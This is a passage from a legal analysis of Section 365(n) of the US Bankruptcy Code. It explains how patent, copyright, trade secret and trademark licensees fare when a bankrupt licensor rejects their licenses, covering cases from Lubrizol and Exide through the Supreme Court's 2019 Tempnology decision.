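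All six items count only "to the extent protected by applicable nonbankruptcy law". The Bankruptcy Code therefore creates no new intellectual property, and a court must look to patent law, copyright law or state trade secret law to decide whether anything is protected. If a licensor has published its secret formula, the formula is no longer a trade secret, and anyone can use it, including the licensee. But the licensee probably cannot use Section 365(n) to make the trustee hand over samples or technical files that the license promised, because the trustee's duty to deliver is tied to intellectual property.

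### What the Senate draft would have added

The Senate committee's draft defined "intellectual property" more broadly than the Act does. Congress enacted the House's wording, which the House Judiciary Committee had revised in September 1988 to refer to the federal patent and copyright statutes.

| Subject | Senate committee's draft | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Trade secret | Trade secret |
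| Research | Confidential research or development information | Not listed |
| Inventions | Invention, process, design or plant, including patents | The same four, if "protected under title 35" |
| Patent applications | Included with inventions | Listed separately |
| Plant varieties | Included with inventions | Listed separately |
| Creative works and software | Work of authorship, including copyrights | Work of authorship "protected under title 17" |
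| Chip designs | Mask work | Mask work "protected under chapter 9 of title 17" |

The House committee wanted the Bankruptcy Code to be consistent with other federal statutes and did not want to expand terms that those statutes already defined. It gave no reason for leaving out confidential research. The Senate committee had said it included confidential research because some states defined trade secrets narrowly but protected other confidential technical information under different rules, and it wanted to cover licensees of that information too.

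The omission could matter to a drug company that licenses another company's data from abandoned experiments. Under the *Restatement* definition, a trade secret must be something a business uses, and a court could find that nobody was using the results of a failed project. The Senate draft would have protected this licensee as long as state law treated the data as confidential, but under the Act the licensee must persuade the court that the data is a trade secret.

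Section 107(b) of the Bankruptcy Code makes it hard for a licensee to argue that "trade secret" is broad enough to include confidential research and that the omission therefore changed nothing. Section 107(b) allows courts to keep sensitive filings private, and it covers "a trade secret or confidential research, development, or commercial information". Both committees referred to it in their reports. A court will hesitate to treat trade secrets and confidential research as the same thing in one part of the Code when Congress has named them separately in another.

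Limiting the inventions covered to those protected under title 35 probably took little protection away from licensees, at least within the United States. The Senate draft also covered unpatented inventions protected by other law, but that law is usually trade secret law, and the Act covers trade secrets anyway.

The change also weakened a piece of legislative history useful to licensees. The Senate committee described the definition in its own draft as broad and wrote that courts should interpret it "liberally". A licensee with a doubtful case will want to quote that advice, but the trustee can answer that Congress enacted a narrower definition, and can quote the House committee's reluctance to expand its terms.

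### Foreign patents and copyrights

A US patent has no effect in Japan, so a company that sells worldwide often needs licenses under the patents of several countries. The definition's references to titles 35 and 17 appear to exclude foreign rights. The law firm Cooley (2014) lists "U.S. patents" in its summary of the definition, and Menell (2007), a law professor at Berkeley, discussed foreign copyrights among the limits on its scope. *Trademarks & Section 365(n)* (2018), an article in a bankruptcy law journal, again discussed whether the definition covers foreign rights.

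The definition arguably includes some foreign rights, because it covers inventions and works rather than patents and copyrights. A program written in France normally has copyright protection in the United States too, so it is a "work of authorship protected under title 17". A license to sell the program in France is arguably a license of a right to that work. The same reasoning would apply to an invention with both a US and a Japanese patent, but not to one with only a Japanese patent.

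The phrase "to the extent protected" counts against this argument, because title 17 does not protect the program in France. The House committee's statement that it was covering property protected by federal patent and copyright laws also counts against it. A licensee would be safer to assume that Section 365(n) does not cover foreign patents and copyrights.

Under that reading, a Japanese patent application could arguably qualify until it became a Japanese patent, because the definition does not tie patent applications to title 35. Congress is very unlikely to have intended this odd result, and a court might avoid it by reading "patent application" to mean a US application.

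The Senate draft would have been easier to apply to foreign patents because it required only protection under "nonbankruptcy law," which, read literally, includes Japanese patent law. But the Senate committee mentioned only federal and state law when it explained that phrase, so the draft might not have settled the question. Since 2019, a licensee whose foreign rights fall outside the definition can rely on the Supreme Court's general rule that rejection does not revoke rights already granted.

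### Which contracts qualify

Even for the right kind of property, Section 365(n) applies only if the trustee rejects an executory contract and the debtor is "a licensor of a right to intellectual property".

Section 365(n) applies only when the debtor is the party that granted the license. It does not help a bankrupt licensee that wants to keep or transfer its license, and the Senate committee left those cases to other parts of Section 365. The debtor must be "a licensor" but need not own the intellectual property. A company that holds a license and grants sublicenses seems to fit the wording, though it can give its sublicensees no more rights than it has.

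The contract must also license a right to intellectual property, so Section 365(n) may protect only part of an agreement. Tempnology had given its licensee, Mission Product Holdings, a nonexclusive license to certain patents, copyrights and trade secrets, along with an exclusive right to distribute some of its cooling products. As Cooley describes the 2015 ruling, the bankruptcy court held that Section 365(n) let Mission keep using the licensed technology but did not protect its distribution rights, because a right to distribute goods is not intellectual property.

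The Act applies to bankruptcy cases filed on or after October 18, 1988, regardless of when the license was signed. For example, it covers a license signed in 1980 if the licensor filed for bankruptcy in 1990.

The last condition is that the contract be executory. The House committee wrote that a license "must first be executory" before the bill could apply, and the Senate committee wrote that the bill did not change the test for whether a contract is executory. Congress therefore protected licensees against the effects of rejection but left courts to decide which licenses a trustee can reject, under the same disputed test as before.

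### Fully paid licenses

For example, a hospital chain pays a software company $2 million for a perpetual right to run and modify a scheduling program. The chain receives the source code, the human-readable version that programmers edit, and has no further duties. If the software company later goes bankrupt, the contract is not executory under the Countryman test, so the trustee cannot reject it and Section 365(n) does not apply.

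The hospital chain should not need Section 365(n). The Supreme Court explained in 2019 that a bankruptcy estate has no greater rights than the debtor had before filing. The software company could not have canceled a license that the hospital chain had fully paid for, so the trustee cannot cancel it either. Even under *Lubrizol*, a licensee lost its rights only if the trustee could reject the contract.

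The hospital chain is worse off if it never received the source code, for example because the software company promised a copy on request and the chain had not asked for one before the bankruptcy. If the contract were executory, the chain could keep its rights under Section 365(n) and require the trustee to hand over the existing code. Because the contract is not executory, the statute provides no such right, and the chain may have only an unsecured claim for the broken promise, even though it has paid the full price. A licensee in this position may therefore want the court to find its contract executory.

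An argument that a license is executory may well succeed, because few licenses leave the licensee with no duties. A trade secret license almost always requires the licensee to keep the secret, a duty that counted in *Lubrizol*, and *CFLC* shows that even a fully paid patent license can be executory. In courts that use Congress's looser description of an executory contract, a minor reporting duty might be enough.

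If a court finds that a fully paid license is executory, the licensee can elect under Section 365(n) to keep its rights for the rest of the contract's term, or indefinitely if the license is perpetual. It must then keep paying royalties, but none remain due under a fully paid license.

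## Why trademarks were left out and how courts filled the gap

Congress knew in 1988 that *Lubrizol* also threatened trademark licensees. The Senate Judiciary Committee called the rejection of trademark licenses a concern and cited *In re Chipwich, Inc.* (1985), in which a New York bankruptcy court held that a debtor could deprive a licensee of the trademark by rejecting the license. The committee still left trademarks out of the bill. It explained that trademark licenses depend largely on control over the quality of what the licensee sells, and that it could not address this problem without more study.

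### Quality control

Suppose a coffee roaster licenses its name to a company that bottles iced coffee. Shoppers buy the bottle because they know the roaster's coffee, so the roaster sets standards for the beans, tastes samples and can keep its name off a bad batch. If the roaster stops checking and the iced coffee gets worse, shoppers can no longer rely on the name, and the roaster can eventually lose its rights in the trademark. A patent owner doesn't face this risk, because a patent remains valid even if a licensee uses the patented machine to make bad coffee.

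This makes rejection, which is supposed to free the debtor from its continuing duties, harder to apply to a trademark license than to a patent license. A bankrupt patent owner can leave its licensee alone. But if the roaster rejects the license in bankruptcy and the bottler keeps using the name, the roaster must either keep paying someone to check the quality of the bottler's iced coffee or risk losing the trademark, which may be its most valuable asset for creditors.

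The Senate committee therefore postponed legislation to allow "the development of equitable treatment of this situation by bankruptcy courts", meaning that judges would decide what was fair in each case. But the Act contains no such instruction, and the Fourth Circuit had said in *Lubrizol* that judges could not indulge "such equitable considerations" for this type of contract. Bankruptcy judges in that circuit had to follow *Lubrizol* despite the committee's hopes.

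### Reading the omission as an answer

Several bankruptcy courts concluded that Congress had settled the question by leaving trademarks out. In *In re HQ Global Holdings* (2003), a Delaware court held that *Lubrizol* controlled because the Code's definition of intellectual property did not include trademarks, so the debtor's franchisees lost the right to use its trademark when it rejected their agreements. Courts in California and New York reached the same result in 2002 and 2009. Tempnology later urged the same negative inference on the Supreme Court.

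The Supreme Court had reasoned this way in 1984, when it held that debtors could reject union contracts under Section 365 because Congress had not excluded them. But the bankruptcy courts treated *Lubrizol* as national law, when it bound only courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas. Judges elsewhere still had to decide whether the Fourth Circuit had read the Code correctly, and Congress's omission of trademarks from its list didn't settle that question.

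The Senate report does not clearly support either side. It disclaims any inference about contracts "unrelated to intellectual property", but most people would call a trademark intellectual property, so the disclaimer may not cover trademark licenses. The committee's paragraph on trademarks is better evidence that it did not want licensees to lose their rights, because it would then have had no reason to ask for further study or hope for equitable treatment.

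### A battery maker's own name

Exide, a battery maker, sold its industrial battery business to a company now called EnerSys in June 1991 for about $135 million. Exide still made other batteries under its own name, so it kept the trademark and gave EnerSys a perpetual, exclusive, royalty-free license to use it on industrial batteries. In 2000 Exide decided to return to industrial batteries and asked for the name back, but EnerSys refused. Exide bought another industrial battery company and had to compete with EnerSys batteries that carried the Exide name.

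Exide filed under Chapter 11 in 2002 and moved to reject the agreement. The bankruptcy court allowed it and held that EnerSys had lost the right to use the name, and a district court affirmed. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, set those rulings aside. Judge Roth, in *In Re Exide Technologies* (2010), held that the agreement was not executory because EnerSys had paid the full price and run the business for more than ten years, and its remaining duties were too minor to count. One was to meet Exide's quality standards, which the Senate committee had considered central to trademark licensing, but Exide had never given EnerSys any.

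The full Eighth Circuit followed *Exide* in 2014, according to Eisenbach's *Bankruptcy and Intellectual Property*. Lewis Brothers Bakeries had paid $20 million for bread businesses that came with a trademark license. This license did contain explicit quality standards, and in 2012 a three-judge panel had found them important enough to make the contract executory. By 8 votes to 3, the full court looked at the whole sale instead of the license alone and treated the remaining duties as minor.

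Both decisions help a company that bought a business and received a brand name with it. They help the iced-coffee bottler much less, because it bought no business and its duty to meet the roaster's standards is a major part of its contract. An ordinary trademark license will usually be executory, so its licensee needs to know what rejection does.

Judge Thomas Ambro addressed that question in a separate opinion in *Exide*. He agreed that the contract was not executory, but thought the lower courts were also wrong to say that rejection would take the name from EnerSys. He relied on the Senate committee's explanation of the omission. He traced the committee's disclaimer about inferences to George Hahn, the National Bankruptcy Conference's witness, who had asked for such a caveat in the legislative history. In Ambro's view, the courts should have used their equitable powers to give Exide a fresh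 start without taking away trademark rights that EnerSys had fairly bought. He wrote that letting a licensor take back what it had bargained away made bankruptcy "more a sword than a shield".

Ambro's opinion makes two independent arguments. The first, for which he quoted authorities, is that rejection frees the estate from performing but does not cancel the contract. If that is right, EnerSys would have kept the name as a matter of law, without a judge having to consider fairness. The second argument, based on fairness, matters only if rejection does cancel the contract. The licensee then depends on a judge's sense of what is fair, and Ambro gave little guidance on when a licensee should lose.

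### Cupcakes and fairness

Judge Kaplan tried to put the committee's plan into practice in *In re Crumbs Bake Shop, Inc.* (2014). Crumbs, a cupcake chain, closed its shops in July 2014 and filed under Chapter 11 four days later. It had licensed its trademark and trade secrets to six companies, including a coffee seller and a clothing maker. Lemonis Fischer Acquisition Company bought nearly all of Crumbs's assets and argued that the licensees would lose their trademark rights if Crumbs rejected their licenses.

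Kaplan, a bankruptcy judge in New Jersey, held that the licensees could keep their trademark rights and that the sale had not removed them. He agreed with Ambro that Congress wanted courts to decide case by case, and he found it unfair to strip the licensees of rights that Crumbs had bargained away. The buyer objected that it would be left with licensees it had never agreed to accept. Kaplan answered that the buyer had investigated the business before the purchase and could have offered less.

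The buyer also argued that fairness to licensees should matter less when a company has sold its assets and has no business to rescue. Kaplan disagreed. He wrote that the money from such sales goes mainly to lenders and the costs of the case, and that ordinary unsecured creditors usually get very little. He doubted that Congress meant to sacrifice licensees for the benefit of lenders. His point about who gains from rejection is fair, and it applied directly to Crumbs, whose buyer was paying with a credit bid, offsetting the price against debt instead of paying cash.

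On quality control, Kaplan noted that a licensee infringes the trademark if it sells goods that fall short of the owner's standards. The licensee therefore has a reason to maintain quality even after the owner rejects the license. This only partly solves the problem, because someone still has to notice the bad goods and sue, and a bankrupt owner wants to stop paying for that work. The problem was smaller in *Crumbs* because a buyer now owned the trademark and could check the goods.

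Kaplan went further than Ambro by holding that trademark licensees could qualify for the protections of Section 365(n) itself. That is hard to reconcile with a definition that lists six kinds of property and omits trademarks. He drew some support from the Innovation Act of 2013, which passed the House but died in the Senate. The bill would have added trademarks to the definition and required the trustee to keep up any contractual duty to monitor quality. Kaplan took it as a sign that Congress wanted to fix the omission, but it is at least as good evidence that the House thought trademark licensees had no protection under existing law. Reinhart's *Trademarks in Bankruptcy Sales* notes that the American Bankruptcy Institute's reform commission also recommended adding trademarks, in December 2014.

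The case-by-case approach left trademark licensees with the same uncertainty as *Petur*.

### Box fans and the meaning of breach

The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, had already taken a simpler approach in *Sunbeam Products v. Chicago American Manufacturing* (2012). Lakewood, a manufacturer that was losing money on every box fan it sold, hired Chicago American Manufacturing (CAM) to make its fans for the 2009 season and licensed its patents and trademarks to CAM for that purpose. According to Justia's *Sunbeam Prods, Inc. v. Chicago Am. Mfg* (2012), Lakewood expected to need about 1.2 million fans, and CAM was reluctant to prepare for so many. To reassure CAM, Lakewood promised that it could sell any fans Lakewood did not buy.

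A few months later Lakewood's creditors forced it into bankruptcy. The trustee sold the patents and trademarks to Sunbeam, which wanted to sell its own fans without competition from CAM's. The trustee also rejected CAM's contract, but CAM went on selling fans under the Lakewood name, and Sunbeam sued it for infringement.

Section 365(n) let CAM keep using Lakewood's patents, and by the time of the appeal nobody disputed this. But it did not cover the Lakewood trademarks on the finished fans. The bankruptcy judge let CAM sell the fans on grounds of fairness, as Ambro had proposed.

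The Seventh Circuit affirmed the result but refused to rely on fairness. Chief Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that a judge's view of what is equitable cannot override the Code, so he relied on the word "breach" in Section 365(g). A licensor's breach does not end a license outside bankruptcy, and Easterbrook saw no reason for bankruptcy to change that. The debtor's broken promises become a claim for damages, but nothing in this process implies that the licensee's rights "have been vaporized". He also wrote that "an omission is just an omission", rejecting the negative inference from Congress's decision to leave trademarks out of Section 365(n).

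Easterbrook's reading protects a licensee without requiring a judge to compare hardships. It also isn't specific to trademarks, so it amounted to rejecting *Lubrizol* for every kind of license. No federal appeals court had agreed or disagreed with *Lubrizol* in the 27 years since it was decided, but now two circuits were in conflict. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

### The towels that stayed cool

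The conflict reached the Supreme Court through the bankruptcy of Tempnology, which made towels, socks and headbands that stayed cool during exercise. In November 2012, Tempnology gave Mission a nonexclusive license to use its trademarks in selling those products, but kept the right to review and approve nearly every use. When Tempnology filed under Chapter 11 on September 1, 2015, Mission had given notice that it was ending the agreement, and Mission's trademark license had only ten months left. The next day, Tempnology asked to reject the agreement.

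The bankruptcy judge drew the negative inference and held that Mission had lost the trademarks. An appellate panel of bankruptcy judges reversed, following *Sunbeam* and calling *Lubrizol* "draconian", as the American Bankruptcy Institute reports. The First Circuit, which covers most of New England, then sided with the bankruptcy judge by two votes to one. In *In re Tempnology, LLC* (Judge Kayatta, 2018), the court held that Mission had only a claim for damages in place of its trademark license, and also ruled against Mission on its exclusive distribution rights.

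Kayatta argued mainly that if Mission could keep using the trademarks, Tempnology would have to keep monitoring the quality of Mission's goods or risk losing the trademarks permanently, which would make them worth less to Tempnology or to a buyer. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend asks how a debtor can fully reject a trademark license if it must still police the goods. Judge Juan Torruella, dissenting, acknowledged this burden. But according to Duane Morris' *First Circuit Rejects Seventh Circuit's Approach to Rejection of Trademark Licenses* (2018), he pointed out that the licensee also has quality-control duties, which remain enforceable. He favored the case-by-case approach, which the majority rejected.

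The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the First Circuit 8–1 on May 20, 2019. Justice Kagan held that rejection has the same effect as a breach outside bankruptcy, so it cannot take back rights that the contract has already granted. She declined to draw the negative inference from the special provisions because Congress had added them one at a time over about half a century, each in response to a particular problem, and often to overturn a court ruling of the kind Tempnology wanted. In her view, provisions added this way did not show that rejection generally ends the rights a contract has granted.

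The special features of trademarks didn't change the result for the U.S. Supreme Court either. Kagan accepted that a bankrupt trademark owner might have to choose between spending scarce money on quality control and losing a valuable asset. But Section 365 frees a debtor from its duties under a contract, whereas the need to protect a trademark comes from trademark law, which applies to every owner, bankrupt or not. The coffee roaster's trustee can break a promise to the bottler to taste samples every month, and the bottler will have a claim for damages. If the trustee also wants to preserve the trademark, it must pay to do so, just as it would to repair a warehouse roof. This answers Kayatta well, although it leaves the trademark owner's estate with a cost that a patent owner's estate doesn't have.

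No justice defended *Lubrizol* or argued that rejection ends a license. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Licensee May Continue Using a Trademark after Rejection, Supreme Court Rules*, Justice Gorsuch dissented because he thought the Court could not grant effective relief and should have dismissed the case. Mission's trademark license had expired almost three years earlier, and Tempnology's estate had no money left. The majority thought a possible claim for damages was enough for the Court to decide the case.

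Under the decision, a trademark licensee keeps only the rights it would have kept after a breach outside bankruptcy, which may not include the right to use the name. Justice Sotomayor noted in her concurrence that unusual contract terms or state law might lead to a different outcome. If a contract clearly ends the license whenever the owner stops supervising quality, the licensee could be left with only a claim for damages.

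### What is left for Section 365(n)

Foley & Lardner's *The Supreme Court Decision Mission Product Holdings, Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC* (2019) emphasizes that the Court's rule applies to every contract a debtor can reject. A patent licensee would therefore keep its rights after rejection even if Congress had never passed the 1988 Act. This makes Section 365(n) look unnecessary, at least for the problem it was meant to solve.

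Section 365(n) still adds a good deal to the general rule, which mostly leaves the parties to contract law and state law. It replaces much of that law with fixed terms. It sets how long the licensee's rights last, lets the licensee enforce an exclusivity provision, and lets the licensee require the trustee to hand over material that the contract promised. The general rule offers no substitute for that last right. On this view, Section 365(n) is now a detailed code for one class of licensees, and the general rule covers everyone else. Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Holds That Trademark Licensor's Rejection Does Not Rescind or Terminate* describes the decision as putting trademarks on a "similar footing" to other intellectual property. That is true of the basic right to keep using the property, but the details differ, and they don't always favor the licensee that Congress set out to protect.

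A trademark licensee may be able to deduct its damages from its royalties, which Section 365(n) does not allow. Sotomayor pointed out this difference and left Congress to decide whether trademarks should have their own provision. A patent licensee that has suffered large losses and needs nothing more from the licensor might therefore prefer to rely on the general rule instead of Section 365(n). In 2014, when only *Sunbeam* supported this approach, Eisenbach asked whether it was possible. The Supreme Court's later decision made the question more important but did not settle it.

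The statute's wording gives the licensee some support. Section 365(n) provides that a licensee "may elect" to treat the contract as ended or to keep its rights, but does not specify what happens if it does neither. The Senate committee also wrote that the bill left the licensee's rights under Section 365(g) unaffected, so the licensee could still claim damages. If the bill only corrected a mistake about what rejection does, leaving patent licensees worse off than trademark licensees, whom Congress did not protect, would be strange.

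But the committee described the payment terms as "a careful compromise" in which the licensee would keep its rights, even exclusive ones, and the estate would receive its royalties without deductions. If licensees could keep a patent under the general rule and also deduct their damages from the royalties, few would accept the statute's terms unless they needed the estate to hand something over, and the estate would lose the full royalties it was meant to receive. Courts also usually apply a specific provision over a general one when the two conflict. The estate probably has the better argument, and a licensee that relies on the general rule to stop paying full royalties is taking a serious risk.

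Many contracts fall under both sets of rules. Crumbs had licensed its trade secrets along with its name, so a licensee could be using a secret recipe, which Section 365(n) covers, under a trademark, which it does not. If the licensee pays a single royalty for both and the licensor rejects the contract, the licensee may owe the recipe's share in full but be entitled to deduct damages from the trademark's share. Section 365(n) has no formula for dividing the royalty, so the parties would do better to price the two separately when they sign.

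## What the licensee keeps after rejection

*Section 365(n) of the United States Bankruptcy Code* gives a licensee two options once the trustee rejects its license. Under paragraph (1)(A), the licensee can treat the license as ended and claim damages. Under paragraph (1)(B), it can keep its rights to the intellectual property "as such rights existed immediately before the case commenced".

Suppose a trucking company licenses route-planning software from a small developer. The five-year license is exclusive for refrigerated freight, and the trucking company can renew it once for another five years. The developer promises to train dispatchers, fix bugs, supply new versions and defend the company against infringement suits. In March of the second year, the developer files under Chapter 11, and in September it rejects the license.

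### The choice

The first option, which licensees had even under *Lubrizol*, is for the trucking company to stop paying royalties, stop using the software and file an unsecured claim for its losses. This may be sensible if the software is useless without the developer's support, or if a competitor sells something better.

Brumley, the Commerce Department's lawyer, warned that a licensee that chose to treat the contract as ended might think it no longer had to keep the licensor's trade secrets confidential, and that a trustee might then be afraid to reject the license. He asked for a statement in the legislative history that the duty of secrecy continues. The Senate Judiciary Committee printed his letter but did not address the point in its own explanation of the bill, so a careful licensor will put the duty in the license and provide that it survives termination.

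If the trucking company chooses the second option, it keeps its rights for the rest of the five-year term. It can also renew, because the statute includes any extension the licensee can take "as of right". If renewal required the developer's consent, the company's rights would end with the first term unless the trustee or a later owner agreed to extend them.

Section 365(n) sets no deadline for the licensee's choice. A debtor that wants to sell its technology will want an early answer, since a buyer needs to know whether a licensee will keep exclusive rights to it. In *In re Prize Frize* (1994), a Ninth Circuit case that Contreras reprints, the maker of a French-fry vending machine asked the court to let it reject a license and to make the licensee choose.

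### What survives and what stops

What the licensee keeps depends mostly on the Senate committee's distinction between active and passive duties. A promise to improve the technology is an active duty, and it ends with rejection because a trustee usually can't carry on a research program. The committee believed that a passive duty, which requires no action, doesn't burden the estate.

The trucking company can therefore keep running the software, and the trustee must let it. The company loses the training, bug fixes, new versions and legal defense, and has an unsecured claim for their value. Meisler, Ziff and colleagues (2010), in *Rejection of Intellectual Property License Agreements Under Section 365(n)*, cite the House report for two of these losses, training and updates.

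Losing the licensor's legal defense of a patent can seriously hurt a licensee, because a competitor may attack the patent while its owner is bankrupt and cannot pay lawyers. The Senate committee wrote that the licensee could not make the licensor defend the patent. But if the license allows the licensee to conduct the defense itself, that right survives rejection. The licensor gives up little by granting this right when the license is signed, so a licensee should ask for it then.

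Before passing the bill, Congress narrowed the licensee's power to enforce the licensor's promises not to do something. The Senate committee's draft barred the licensee only from enforcing "future affirmative obligations", which would have left it free to enforce those promises, and Brumley read the draft that way. The final text bars specific performance of everything except an exclusivity provision. Representative Edwards told the House that the House report applied equally to the Senate bill in its final form, and on this point the House report is the better guide. The House Judiciary Committee wrote, in a passage quoted by Kayatta, that apart from exclusivity, the licensee's rights "cannot be specifically enforced".

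This leaves some promises of inaction in doubt. A licensee can probably now recover only damages for breach of a most-favored-licensee clause like Lubrizol's. Confidentiality promises are a harder question. If the developer's trustee published the source code, the trucking company's competitors could study it, and an exclusive license to the secrets in it would be worth very little. Meisler and colleagues cite *In re Szombathy* (1996), an Illinois bankruptcy court decision, for the view that the licensor must still honor nondisclosure agreements. Kayatta thought that the Code might protect such a promise if it was closely tied to the license, necessary to carry it out and no real obstacle to the debtor's reorganization, but he did not have to decide. The statutory text is against the licensee here. Its better argument may be that the trustee has a separate duty not to interfere with its right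 to use the secret, and that publishing the secret would interfere with that right.

Meisler and colleagues also consider whether a licensee could keep its support services by putting them in a separate contract. The licensee keeps its rights under "any agreement supplementary to" the license, and the ban on specific performance mentions only the license. Read literally, this might require a trustee to keep providing maintenance promised in a supplementary agreement. They had found no case in which a licensee tried this, and they thought it looked like a way around the statute. It would probably fail, because the rights that survive under either contract are rights "to such intellectual property", and a right to technical support is hard to describe that way.

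### Improvements made after the filing

The developer in the example finishes version 5 of the software in February, a month before it files for bankruptcy, and version 6 in June, during the bankruptcy. If its license covers new versions, the trucking company has a good claim to version 5 but probably has no right to version 6.

The cutoff comes from the words "immediately before the case commenced". The Senate committee read them to mean that the licensee may use the technology as it existed on the day of the filing. This fits the rest of Section 365, which dates the breach to just before the filing. The cutoff also makes practical sense, because the estate paid for Version 6 with money that would otherwise have gone to creditors, and a trustee has less reason to improve a product if an existing licensee can claim the improvement without paying more.

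*Szombathy* applied this cutoff. According to Meisler and colleagues, the case began on August 4, 1994, under Chapter 13, which lets individuals repay debts out of their income, and later moved to Chapter 7. The bankruptcy court held that the licensee had no right to modifications or improvements made after the original filing, and that the move to Chapter 7 did not reset the date. A district court reversed part of the decision in 1997 on other grounds. It noted that the debtor did not dispute the finding about improvements, which was in the debtor's favor, so the appeal left that finding in place but did not really test it. A federal court in Pennsylvania took the same view of improvements in *In re Quad Systems* (2001), an unpublished opinion.

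A licensee can argue for a later cutoff, the date of rejection. In the example, the trucking company would then get version 6, which the developer finished in June, before rejecting the license in September. Meisler and colleagues support this date with a leading bankruptcy treatise and *In re Centura Software Corporation* (2002), from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of California. They read *Centura* as allowing a software licensee to keep improvements made between filing and rejection. But the passage they rely on states only that the licensee could not demand upgrades or patches made after rejection, so the case is weak support for a right to earlier ones.

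The practical argument for the later date is better. A manufacturer may have built several months of improvements into its products by the time the trustee rejects the license, and removing them could be expensive or impossible. The licensee must also keep paying full royalties, even if the parties set the rate assuming that updates were included.

A licensee should plan on keeping rights only to technology that existed at the filing date, although it could also make a textual argument for later versions. Section 365(n) preserves the licensee's "rights" as they existed the day before the filing, and a license may cover technology that the licensor develops later. The licensee could say that its right to future versions already existed on that day. But the Senate committee wrote that the trustee's duty to hand over intellectual property did not extend to "anything which first comes into being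 postpetition", meaning after the filing.

*Three Steps Licensees Can Take to Protect Their IP Rights in Bankruptcy*, a guide from the law firm FBM, warns that a licensee may have no right to use updates made to copyrighted software after the bankruptcy filing. If the trucking company installs version 6 anyway, it risks infringing the developer's copyright. It can instead buy a license to version 6 from the trustee at a negotiated price, or keep version 5 and repair it, which requires the source code and permission to modify it.

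### A right that has not yet arisen

The cutoff can also defeat a license that has not taken effect when the licensor files. Storm Technology had agreed to give Logitech a license to scanner technology if Storm failed to make certain payments, but that condition had not been met when Storm filed for bankruptcy. In *In re Storm Technology* (2001), Judge Morgan held that Section 365(n) preserved no license, because the filing froze Logitech's rights and Logitech had only a contingent right to a license on that day.

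The decision is hard to reconcile with the Senate committee's wish to protect licensees whose terms had not yet begun, such as those waiting for a drug's approval. According to Meisler and colleagues, Morgan declined to follow the legislative history because she thought the text was plain.

The two can be at least partly reconciled. A drug company that signs a license today, to take effect on approval, already has a grant with a delayed start, whereas Logitech had a promise that it would get a license if something went wrong. The distinction is narrow, so a licensee negotiating for backup rights should make sure the contract grants the license now, even if it takes effect later.

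### Exclusivity

Exclusivity is the only promise the licensee can enforce by court order. The Senate committee explained that a licensee with exclusive rights could get an injunction against licensing those rights to anyone else. If the developer's trustee is about to license the software to another refrigerated carrier, the trucking company can ask the court to stop the deal, but the trustee can still license the software to furniture movers.

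Without this right, the trucking company would pay an exclusive licensee's royalties for a nonexclusive license, and its only remedy would be an unsecured claim. The Ninth Circuit left Fenix in that position in *Select-A-Seat*, so Section 365(n) gives the licensee more protection than that decision did.

The committee reasoned that such promises cost the estate nothing, which is only half true. The trustee does no work to honor an exclusive license, but the estate gives up the money a second licensee would have paid. In some cases, the right to license the property to someone else will be the main thing the estate has to sell. Congress knew this and still decided for the licensee, and the committee wrote that the debtor could no longer "expect to sell these rights through rejection".

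How much the licensee can block depends on how the license describes its exclusive field. Kemeta and Invoy were both developing devices that detect disease and measure fat metabolism from a person's breath. In 2009 Kemeta licensed its technology to Invoy. For a list of uses that included weight management and diabetes, Kemeta kept the rights to devices that measured acetone "and no other breath analyte" (an analyte is a substance that a device measures). Invoy got exclusive rights to everything else. After Kemeta's bankruptcy, its secured lender argued that a court should disregard the quoted phrase. The lender said Kemeta's chief executive had agreed to it only because she thought it was meaningless. Without the phrase, Invoy could not have used the technology for diabetes or weight management at all.

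*In re Kemeta, LLC* (Sontchi, 2012) enforced the license as written. A device that measured acetone and one other substance fell within Invoy's exclusive field, even if doctors used it for diabetes. Before Kemeta signed, its own lawyer had warned that Invoy's field was broad, and those terms bound the estate.

An exclusive licensee of a registered copyright also needs to record its license with the Copyright Office. Copyright law treats an exclusive license as a transfer of ownership, and FBM warns that the trustee may be able to undo an unrecorded license under Section 544 of the Code. Section 365(n) does not prevent this. The Senate committee wrote that the trustee's duty not to interfere does not protect the licensee from the avoiding powers.

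### Towels are not intellectual property

Tempnology's agreement with Mission raised the question of how broadly to read the word "exclusivity." Mission had a nonexclusive patent license, but it wanted to keep its exclusive right to sell some of Tempnology's products in the United States, including cooling towels, wraps, hoodies and bandanas.

The statute lets a licensee enforce "any exclusivity provision of such contract", and Mission argued that this meant every exclusivity provision in the agreement. The First Circuit disagreed in 2018. Judge Kayatta pointed out that the phrase is in a parenthetical within a longer phrase about the licensee's rights "to such intellectual property". It therefore covers an exclusive license to use a patent, but not an exclusive right to sell goods that appears in the same contract as a patent license.

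Mission's second argument was that its right amounted to an exclusive patent license, since nobody else could use Tempnology's patents to make those towels for sale in Mission's territory. Kayatta answered that Tempnology could still use the patents to make other products. The restriction on selling towels would also have applied in the same way without the patents. Mission then argued that its nonexclusive license was worth little without the distribution rights. Kayatta replied that Mission could still sublicense the technology, modify it and make its own products with it, and that if this was worth little, most of the contract's value had always been in distribution.

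The ruling is a sound reading of the text, and the Supreme Court's 2019 reversal concerned only the trademark license. The Court's general rule probably doesn't help an exclusive distributor either. Rejection cannot take back rights already granted, but a promise not to sell towels to anyone else concerns the debtor's future conduct, so the debtor may break it and owe damages. Mission hinted at an argument that its exclusivity survived apart from Section 365(n), but the First Circuit held that the argument came too late because Mission had not raised it in the bankruptcy court.

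Much therefore depends on how the parties draft the deal. If Tempnology had given Mission an exclusive license under its patents to make and sell cooling towels, Mission would have had a strong case. Kayatta distinguished *Prize Frize* on this ground, because the licensee there held an exclusive license to the technology in the vending machine. Software distributors are in a better position than towel distributors because copyright controls the sale of copies of a program, so an exclusive right to sell them is a right to intellectual property. In *Centura*, the licensee had the exclusive right to market and sell a company's software in Britain and Ireland, and the debtor did not dispute that Section 365(n) protected this right.

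### Getting hold of the technology

A right to use technology is of limited value if the licensor still has the only copy of something the licensee needs. Under paragraph (n)(3), if a licensee that has elected to keep its rights makes a written request, the trustee must hand over the intellectual property it holds, including any "embodiment" of it, but only "to the extent provided" in the license or a supplementary agreement. If the trucking company's license entitles it only to the installed program, the company can't use paragraph (n)(3) to get the source code.

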